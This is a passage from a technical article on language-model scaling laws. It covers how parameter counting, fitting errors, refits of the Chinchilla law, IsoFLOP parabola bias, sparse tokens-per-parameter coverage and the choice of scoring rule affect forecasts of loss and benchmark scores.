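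Other groups have since found that the exponent depends on which parameters are counted. In Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer transformers, model size and text grew at nearly equal rates as compute increased when the count included embeddings, but the exponent for model size was 0.74 when it excluded them. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studied networks whose units communicate in pulses. One set of runs gave exponents of 0.75 without embeddings, 0.62 with only the parameters used in matrix multiplications, and 0.56 with all parameters, each with an R-squared of about 0.996.

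### Why six decades were not enough

The model sizes in the 2020 study span 6.3 decades in non-embedding parameters but only 3.6 in total parameters. The first range is nearly five times the average in the survey of published fractals and should make a bend easy to see, but it exaggerates how much the models differed. A model with 790 non-embedding parameters has about 440,000 in total by Pearce and Song's formula, and one with 1.58 billion has 1.64 billion. The exaggeration is worst at the small end, where going from 790 to 100,000 non-embedding parameters makes the whole model only five times larger. Because the conversion changes with model size, this is harder to correct than the overstated range in plots that measured clouds by area instead of width, which was off by a constant factor of two in decades.

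A straight line still fits the distorted curve well. A least-squares line through seven exact points from the formula, spaced by factors of ten from 1,000 to 1 billion non-embedding parameters, has a slope of 0.78 and an R-squared of 0.995, although the curve's local slope rises from 0.76 to 0.96 and then falls to 0.54. At a thousand times the compute of the last point, the line gives a model with about 390 billion parameters, while the curve gives 37 billion.

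The local slope would have been a better guide. Between the last two of those points it is 0.56, already close to the value that holds for larger models. A fit to only the upper two decades would have made a better forecast despite covering a much shorter range, because it would have given less weight to models that consisted mostly of embeddings.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their findings conflicted. Their allocation rule increased the training text as roughly C^0.27, but their results on overfitting, where a model memorises its training text, implied that the text should grow as C^0.54. They calculated that their laws would contradict each other at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and must break down by that point. Gopher's training budget was about two-thirds of that amount. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the contradiction might mark the point where a model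 had learned everything it could from text, but with hindsight a wrong exponent was the simpler explanation.

Only some errors in the horizontal variable change the slope. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* deliberately altered the Chinchilla parameter counts and refitted the loss formula. Multiplying every count by the same factor left α almost unchanged, because it only shifts the points sideways on a log-log plot. Adding a constant to every count did change α, which rose from 0.20 to 0.48 as the constant went from −40 million to +40 million. With β near 0.37, the allocation exponent falls from about 0.65 to 0.43. These are extreme cases, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters, but leaving out embeddings distorts the counts in a similar way. The published Chinchilla counts differ from a standard calculation by 4% to 15%, and correcting them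 barely changes the fit because the error is close to a constant factor.

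## Refitting the Chinchilla law

Repeating the Chinchilla fit changed the results much more than correcting the parameter counts, which barely affects them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI recovered the data from a scatter plot published by Hoffmann and colleagues. Each point's position gives a training run's compute and model size, and its colour gives the loss. The image file stores positions and colours exactly, but the colour scale has only 256 steps, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. The researchers recovered 245 runs, left out five with unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the other 240.

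### Four fits of one formula

The table compares their constants with the published ones and those from two later fits. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, made the later fits mainly to check their software, using 217 runs below 10^21 FLOP. One fit minimises squared errors, and the other uses a Huber loss, which gives large misses less weight. The last row applies each set of constants to Gopher's training budget.

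| | Published | *Chinchilla Scaling* | Czech and colleagues, Huber | Czech and colleagues, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Over 400 | 240 | 217 | 217 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 ± 0.03 | 1.83 | 1.91 |
| A | 406 | 482 ± 125 | 326 | 511 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 ± 0.02 | 0.324 | 0.351 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 4,880 | 14,100 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 ± 0.02 | 0.408 | 0.459 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.454 | 0.513 ± 0.02 | 0.557 | 0.567 |
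| Best model size (billions) | 40 | 72 | 117 | 124 |

The first two sets of constants differ in B by a factor of five, but both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The published law has a lower floor and a larger data penalty, and at that point these differences cancel. For Chinchilla, the published constants give a loss of 1.92 and the new ones give 1.97.

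B is so uncertain because a change in β can offset a change in B. Raising β by its standard error of 0.02 makes D^β about 60% larger at 20 billion tokens, so B has to rise by 60%, almost exactly its own standard error, to keep the penalty the same.

The best model size varies threefold across the table. The later fits use fewer runs and different fitting criteria, so the table doesn't show which difference matters more. But the choice of size has little effect on the loss. With the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using Gopher's compute budget to train a model with 124 billion parameters instead of 72 billion raises the loss by 0.003, as much as wasting a tenth of the compute would. The effect is small because the curve of loss against model size is nearly flat around its minimum, which also makes the minimum hard to find.

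### An interval fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* puts the standard error at 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times as wide as the original interval. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 runs.

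The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues' program averaged the misfit over the runs instead of adding it up. A fitting routine adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the next step improves the fit too little. Averaging made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the routine stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors later confirmed this explanation.

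The same mistake narrowed the interval. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs. Each refit stopped close to where it started, so the results barely differed.

Rounding added a further error for anyone who used the printed formula. The paper gives β as 0.28, but its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty 13% too large.

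The refit also removed a contradiction in the original study. The published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20, in line with the original study's other two methods.

### Parabolas that miss the minimum

One of those other methods fits a parabola to the IsoFLOP curve at each budget, with log N on the horizontal axis, instead of fitting the full formula. It takes the best size from each parabola, then fits a straight line to those sizes against compute on log-log axes. The method is popular because it is simple and needs no starting guesses. Czech and colleagues tested it on noise-free data calculated from the Chinchilla formula and still got the wrong answer.

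The error arises because an IsoFLOP curve is not a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N*, where N* is the best size at a given budget. Raising N by some factor lowers D by the same factor, so the formula becomes

L = E + K·[e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β].

K depends on the budget, but the expression in brackets does not. If α equals β, the curve is symmetric and the parabola's minimum matches the true one. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster toward small models than toward large ones. A parabola is symmetric, so its minimum then falls at a larger model size than the true minimum.

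Suppose the experimenter tries 15 sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from N*/g to g·N*. Expanding the formula around w = 0 shows that the parabola's minimum is too high by about

(α − β)·(ln g)²/9

in natural-log units. Going from a twofold grid (g = 2) to a sixteenfold one quadruples ln g and makes the error 16 times larger. In the simulations with Chinchilla's exponents, the intercept of the final line was off by 0.3% with the twofold grid and 4.1% with the sixteenfold one. The intercept is itself a logarithm, and the larger error means that the line recommends 5.1% too few tokens. With exponents that differ by a factor of three, the shortfall reaches 23%.

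The parabola's estimate is off by the same factor at every budget, so the final line still has exactly the right slope, but its forecasts are off by that factor too.

Fitting a parabola is an exception to the rule that a wider range is better, because a parabola is accurate only near the minimum. But the loss changes so little across a narrow grid that scatter can hide the minimum. At 1 billion parameters, the Chinchilla law gives a loss only about 0.02 higher for a model half or twice the best size, while the scatter in real experiments is typically 0.01 to 0.05.

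Guessing the centre wrong also does more harm when the grid is narrow. A twofold grid centred at three times the best size runs from 1.5 to 6 times that size, so it misses the minimum. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the fitted slope stays the same, but it changes if that factor drifts as compute grows. Czech and colleagues saw grids that were visibly off-centre by varying amounts in published curves from Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

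### The cost for Llama 3

Meta used the parabola method for Llama 3. Czech and colleagues recovered the data from Meta's figure and reproduced its reported exponent for training text, 0.537. At the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the largest Llama 3 model, the line fitted by the parabola method gives about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the five-parameter formula. If the direct fit is right, following the line would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

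This estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The IsoFLOP budgets span 3.2 decades, and the final budget is 3.6 decades above the largest of them. The estimate also assumes that the Chinchilla formula holds up to the final budget.

The biases from the noise-free simulations explain little of the disagreement. Llama 3's two exponents are nearly equal, and a simulation with similar exponents and a strongly drifting centre showed only 0.2% of the budget wasted. Most of the difference came from particular runs. After Czech and colleagues removed points far to one side of the minimum and budgets whose curves had no clear minimum, the two methods gave nearly the same result. The $1.4 million is therefore better evidence that the method is sensitive to untidy data than that fitting a parabola wastes much of the budget.

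They recommend fitting the full formula directly, but searching only over α and β instead of all five parameters. For any given α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B. The parabola method has no bias on simulated data with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids, but the variance of its exponent estimates was still about eight times that of the direct fit.

### Runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters

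Fitting the full formula requires runs that vary model size and the amount of training text separately. Many developers instead train every model in a scaling ladder with the same number of tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a ladder can determine.

If every run uses k tokens per parameter, then D = kN and the formula becomes

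L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β).

If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α).

The data determine only the sum in brackets, so every pair of A and B with the same sum fits equally well, no matter how many runs there are or how wide a range of model sizes they cover.

If k = 20 and α = β = 0.35, the sum A + B/k^β is about 750 both for A = 400, B = 1,000 and for A = 680, B = 201. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both pairs predict a loss 0.53 above the floor. With 200 billion tokens, the first pair predicts 0.39 and the second 0.50. Both fits match every run in the ladder, but they would lead someone deciding whether to buy more data to opposite conclusions.

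In practice the exponents usually differ a little, but this doesn't help much. With the published Chinchilla values, the ratio of the two terms changes by only 15% for each tenfold increase in model size. Kricheli and colleagues measure the problem with a condition number, which here is the variance of the worst-determined combination of A and B divided by that of the best-determined one. It grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it.

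A second ratio solves the problem even when the exponents are equal, because it gives a second sum, and A and B can be found from two sums. The ratios should be far apart. An approximate rule, which aims for a condition number of at most 100, implies that an even split between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter is enough, while 20 and 100 are too close. The rule is only a first check, because an exact calculation for one set of model sizes gave the closer pair a condition number of 80, which is within the limit.

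Kricheli and colleagues applied the rule to 24 published sets of runs, and 13 failed. Chinchilla's runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so poor coverage doesn't explain the errors in its published constants.

They also trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters to compare two designs. The first used 12 ratios between 1 and 5, a range of 0.7 decades. The second combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, which spread the ratios from about 0.2 to 55. Fits from the second design predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Fits from the first design had a higher average R-squared on their own training runs (0.985 against 0.953) but a lower one on the held-out runs (0.837 against 0.932).

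The 1,500 comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse the same trained models with different formulas and different random starts for the fit. On data released by other groups, the advantage largely disappeared. When each design had the same number of runs, the better-spread one won 47% of comparisons on five collections of fully trained models, and 50% on a larger set of ten. The algebra for a single ratio is certain, but these results don't establish how much spread a ladder with several ratios needs.

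### Different forecasts from nearly equal fits

Even with good coverage, very different curves can fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an example with ten losses at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. The underlying curve is a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, with 2% noise and no floor. They designed it so that several laws would fit it about equally well, and fitted the usual formula for loss against compute:

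L = E + A·C^(−α).

A fitting routine minimises the fitting loss, a measure of total misfit that is separate from the language model's own loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits with fitting losses within 1% of the minimum. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest budget in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same model loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

That figure is so large partly because it compares compute, and the curves are almost flat near a floor, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. Measured in loss, all the fits within 1% of the best lie between 0.120 and 0.239 at that budget, a factor of two.

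The curve that generated the data continues down to 0.045, far below that range. The formula can represent the change of exponent only as the approach to a floor, so every near-best fit flattens too early. The range shows how much forecasts from one formula can differ, but it does not include the error from using the wrong formula.

The best fit is off by about 6% on average, whereas 2% noise alone would produce an average error of 1.6%. Someone who had repeated a few runs to measure the noise could have seen from the residuals that the formula was wrong.

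A tolerance of 1% is strict for ten points. With ordinary squared errors, a standard 95% test would not reject a fit whose total squared error was 50% above the minimum. The data are therefore probably consistent with a wider range of forecasts than the one above.

### How the search guarantees its answer

The standard routine starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one and keeps the best. It can't show that no better fit exists elsewhere. Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound, which can. They first rewrite the formula as

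L = E + G·r^s,

where s is the natural logarithm of the budget divided by the smallest budget in the data, G is the loss above the floor at that smallest budget, and r = e^(−α). Since s is never negative, raising E, G or r never lowers a prediction. The search then works as follows:

1. Take a box, meaning a range of values for each of E, G and r. Setting all three to their lowest values, and then to their highest, gives the lowest and highest prediction for each data point.
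2. If a measured loss lies outside those two predictions, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer one. Combining these unavoidable misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss in the box.
3. Discard the box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise split it in two and repeat.
4. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

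A second search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among the boxes that could still contain a near-best fit. The guarantee applies only within the ranges chosen at the start. In the ten-point example, the search showed that the better of the two fits was within 0.02% of the minimum. The other was nearly as good, so poor optimization explains almost none of the 74.6-fold gap.

### Four published ladders

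Mlodozeniec and Frei also fitted the five-parameter formula to four real scaling ladders.

| Ladder | Runs | Compute (FLOP) | Decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's runs on DCLM, a public text collection | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^22 | 3.2 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 2.7 |
| Delphi, an open set of models | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 | 2.0 |

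They ran the standard routine from 3,125 starting points and recorded its fitting loss. They then searched for other fits that were at least as good, and kept the two with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest budget, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two forecasts by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

Part of this spread reflects poor optimization. The standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum, and a poor standard fit is easier for the alternatives to match. More starting points usually, but not always, narrowed the spread. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

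It is unknown how much of the spread would remain with a perfect routine, because guaranteed ranges for five parameters at such small tolerances took too much computing. As a rough guide, in ordinary least squares with about 120 runs, a 95% test would not reject a fit whose squared error was 3% above the minimum. Most of the spread is therefore probably real ambiguity where the standard fit is only 2% above the minimum, but where it is 180% above, the data could rule out many of the fits that the comparison allowed. The search for alternatives was also only local, so the full spread at each target could be wider than reported.

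### What an exponent's standard error leaves out

Even a precise exponent can have these problems. Gundlach's 2025 study of algorithmic progress, for example, also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million parameters, subtracted a fixed floor of 1.9 from every loss, and fitted a power law to the best results for each design. The transformer's exponent was 0.093. They extrapolated both lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

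Suppose a fit like this gives the exponents to within 0.001. Over five decades of extrapolation, an error of that size in the LSTM exponent changes the estimated saving by about 13%, and an error of 0.01 changes it by a factor of more than three. Differences of about 0.01 between experiments are common. Porian and colleagues' transformer exponents, for example, ranged from 0.092 to 0.106.

Gundlach and colleagues were more concerned about hyperparameters than about scatter around the line. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and thought that more tuning at every size might improve how LSTMs scale. A standard error can't account for this, because it reflects only the runs they made, with the settings and floor they chose.

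### A formula that couples size and data

The Chinchilla formula also assumes that model size and training text affect the loss independently. Adding text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* tests this by estimating how the benefit of extra text changes with model size, without assuming a formula. On a grid of about 400 runs from an earlier project called Farseer, larger models generally gained more from extra text. The paper therefore adds one exponent, k:

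L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, extra text helps a large model more than a small one. The fitted values of k were 0.41 on the Farseer runs and 0.31 on SK-Grid, a new set of 134 runs.

The next table gives the average percentage error of each formula's predictions, after fitting to all the runs not held out for testing.

| Runs predicted | Farseer, Chinchilla formula | Farseer, coupled formula | SK-Grid, Chinchilla formula | SK-Grid, coupled formula |
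|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More text | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the range in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The coupled formula did better in every row. In the hardest test, far beyond the range, its error was about a seventh of the other formula's on SK-Grid, with only three test runs, but the two errors were nearly equal on the seven Farseer runs. A nine-parameter formula from the Farseer project was less accurate than the coupled one in most tests, so extra parameters alone probably don't explain the improvement.

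The coupled formula's advantage over the Chinchilla formula was larger when the runs covered less of the grid. *Skaling* also tests a design that trains small models on varying amounts of text and models of varying sizes on little text. On the Farseer data, this design used about a tenth of the compute. The Chinchilla formula's error on far extrapolations rose to 9.8%, while the coupled formula's was 1.5%.

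A simpler method, fitting a separate power law in compute at each fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, also did well. On the Farseer runs with the most compute at each of 14 ratios, its average error was 0.99%, compared with 0.60% for the coupled formula and 2.34% for the Chinchilla formula. Near the best ratio, it was slightly more accurate than the coupled formula. However, it can't be used to find the best ratio, because each power law was fitted to only one.

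Better forecasts did not determine the value of the floor, E. On the Farseer data, the fitted E was 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with the coupled one. A value of k below 1 makes the loss fall more slowly at large scales, so it can produce flattening that the Chinchilla formula represents with a floor. None of the runs was large enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice of formula also affects how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. A factor of ten beyond the Farseer data, the two formulas give recommended ratios of tokens to parameters that differ about tenfold. Under the coupled formula, the recommended ratio falls as compute grows, which agrees with estimates that assume no formula. On SK-Grid, the ratio rises under the same formula. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was much closer to 1, and the coupled formula was about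 as accurate as the one it was meant to replace.

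## Benchmark scores against compute

The formulas in the last two sections predict loss, but developers usually want to know which tasks a model will be able to do. They measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of scored tasks. Loss can fall smoothly while a benchmark score stays flat over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climbs steeply.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model has to get every step right, and its errors are independent. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of completing the task is p^10. The table also assumes that the loss per step, −ln p, falls in inverse proportion to the square root of compute.

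| Relative compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 19 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 180 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 3,400 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% |

The first two rows are 1.3 decades apart, the average range in the survey of published fractals. Accuracy per step improves tenfold across that range, but even the better model has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks. A line fitted to two scores of zero would be flat and would predict zero at any budget. A score of zero on 100 tasks shows only that the accuracy per step is probably below about 0.7.

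Taking logarithms undoes the distortion:

−ln(chance of success) = 10·(−ln p).

The left side follows the same power law as the loss per step. But using this requires measuring very small, nonzero success rates, and measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of attempts.

Raising per-step accuracy to the tenth power also magnifies the effect of small errors in the loss. If per-step accuracy levels off at 0.95, the success rate can reach 60%, but if it levels off at 0.9, the limit is 35%. Two loss curves that fit the data almost equally well can therefore imply very different scores if their floors differ.

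### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then their scores jumped at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumped at 10^23 FLOP.

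Another of their examples, Word in Context, shows that a flat line can mislead. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, beat chance with about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3.

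Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates the jump. Their explanation works like the ten-step example, with the tokens of an answer as the steps. They rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, and the jump became a gradual improvement. When they tested the models on more problems, even the small models scored above chance under the original rule.

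They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities identified in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of BIG-bench tasks use those rules, because a common rule will account for many abilities, whether sudden or not.

Too few models can also make a rise look sudden. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest two are 1.4 decades apart in size, so a rise spread over a decade between them would look like a jump.

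Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among models whose scores were near chance. They still thought the explanation incomplete, partly because sudden abilities also appeared on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. Partial credit has problems too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points out that token edit distance can count an arithmetic error of 7,000 as a single edit.

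The strongest evidence against a purely scoring-based explanation comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them repeatedly during training, and plotted the scores against loss instead of compute. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school maths problems in English and Chinese, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

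For the exam questions, the threshold remained when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve it without learning any answers. On a question with four options, putting all the probability on a random option gives an average Brier score of 1.5, while giving each option 25% gives 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading the probability evenly instead of guessing one option with certainty. This weakens one of the tests by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in which LaMDA's abilities no longer appeared suddenly when measured by the Brier score.

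Some tasks also have a threshold that no scoring rule can remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Scoring rules therefore explain many sudden rises, but probably not all. Even when the scoring rule is the cause, a forecaster has to find a finer measure that improves steadily and work out how it relates to the score.

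### Laws that link loss to scores

The usual forecasting method has two steps. It first predicts loss from compute, then predicts the score from the loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common choice for the second step, an S-shaped curve:

score = c + a/(1 + e^(−b(L − L₀))).

Here c is the starting score, a is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint, and b, which is negative, sets its steepness. Well before the midpoint, the curve is close to

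score = c + (a·e^(−b·L₀))·e^(b·L).

Data from that part determine only the product in brackets. A curve with a small rise and a nearby midpoint fits the data as well as one with a large rise and a more distant midpoint, so the early data can't show how high the score will go.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often scores follow a simple trend. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, plotted each task's score against loss, and sorted the plots into six categories.

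| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Predictable: close to a straight line after a simple transformation | 18 |
| Trendless | 9 |
| Noisy | 7 |
| Non-monotonic: the trend changes direction | 6 |
| Inverse: scores worsen as loss improves | 4 |
| Breakthrough: flat, then a steep rise | 2 |

Only 39% of the tasks were predictable. Of the 28 that were not, only two showed a sudden rise, although some of the tasks with no trend might rise suddenly beyond the range of the data.

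A narrow range can also hide a trend. In a second set of models, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was easier to see in the first set, which covered a wider range of losses.

The trends also depended on the validation data, the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models, so RedPajama looked better. When they measured loss on computer code, C4 looked better. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons, but the measured losses changed by different amounts for the two groups of models.

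The figure of 39% is less solid than these examples, because Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the plots by eye and gave no numerical threshold. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, had OpenAI's o3 model label the same 46 plots. With a strict prompt, o3 labelled three tasks predictable, and with prompts closer to the original definition, it labelled between 23 and 30 predictable. Two runs of the same prompt gave 24 and 30. The experiment shows that the definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but it doesn't measure how consistently people classify such plots, since o3 supplied all the new labels. Sixteen tasks, or 35%, did not count as predictable under any of the labellings, so the finding that many tasks scale irregularly still holds.

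Robertson suggests a numerical rule, such as requiring an R-squared of at least 0.9. That would make the labels reproducible, but R-squared is a poor guide to whether the trend continues.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that benchmark scores differ substantially among models trained with similar compute, and that training after the main run complicates the relationship between compute and scores. It therefore examines what score is attainable with a given amount of compute, instead of what score to expect from a typical model.

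### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known success. The company forecast how well GPT-4 would do on problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

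where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem, the average is over problems, and α and k are positive constants. This is the same use of logarithms that straightens the curve in the ten-step example.

The formula can't use a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI included only problems that every model in the analysis had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It also left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot shows the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems, and the forecast for it was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

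The result shows that a score can be predictable over a thousandfold range of compute when small models already succeed occasionally. It doesn't cover problems that the small models never solved, which are the ones where an ability could appear suddenly. OpenAI cautioned that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

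A later test of a similar formula found that it extrapolated reliably over a shorter range. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models spanning about five decades of compute on 128 school maths problems. They fitted the formula to models trained with less compute and predicted the pass rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within about two decades of the target's compute. Even then, the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, that would mean a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

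The two results are not directly comparable because OpenAI chose problems that its small models could solve, while Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used a random sample and included models partway through training. They also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that each model assigned to a set of written solutions. The fitted constants were stable even when all the models in the fit used five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before. To use this method before training a model, one would also have to forecast the probability it will assign to those solutions.

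### Adding bends to the formula

When a curve bends, another option is to fit the bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws smoothly. With one bend, or "break", their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f).

Here y is an error or another measure of performance, x is compute or another measure of scale, and a is the floor. When x is much smaller than d, the square bracket is close to 1, and y − a has slope −c₀. When x is much larger than d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). A smaller f makes the bend sharper. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

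With enough breaks, the broken law can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. It predicted larger, held-out runs more accurately than any of four simpler formulas on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. In most of these tests, however, the fitted points already included the region around a break.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several inputs, such as model size, training steps and the amount of text. The extended formula made the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and eight of nine language tasks. On held-out losses from the original Chinchilla experiments, its typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula. A simpler version also had an error of 0.4%, so most of the gain there did not depend on the full version.

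Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that forecasts scores. They trained it on data from 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of a validation text, and predicts the scores for the rest of training.

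| | Neural network | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on held-out runs (percentage points) | 1.99 | 3.56 |
| Correct choice of the better of two runs | 76.6% | 63.7% |

Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve one advantage in the comparison, the true future loss. But the curve did not use the new run's early scores, and they attribute about 90% of the improvement to replacing the curve with a network that did. Using those scores isn't enough by itself, since an existing network for extrapolating learning curves also used them and did about as well as the S-shaped curve.

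The new network also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts, and its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores. It worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest in its training data had 1 billion. However, each forecast starts from the early part of the same run. Going from 20% of a run to the end is a fivefold increase in training, or 0.7 decades, which is much less than the range of OpenAI's forecast.

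### Bends that lie beyond the data

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers to test how close the data must come to a bend in the curve before a fit can extrapolate past it. The curve bends at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, beyond the bend.

Their formula shows why points before the bend help so little. If c₁ is 1 and the floor is zero, a gentle bend (f = 1) lowers the curve by 9% at a tenth of the scale where the bend occurs, but a sharp one (f = 0.1) lowers it by only 0.01% at half that scale. If individual runs scatter by 5%, detecting that 0.01% difference at two standard errors would take about a million runs, even if the rest of the curve were known exactly.

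Caballero, Jaini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with noiseless simulated data. Their example was a puzzle in which the answer depends on four hidden bits out of 40, and a network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. Their formula could predict the later improvement only if the fitted points came close enough to the bend.

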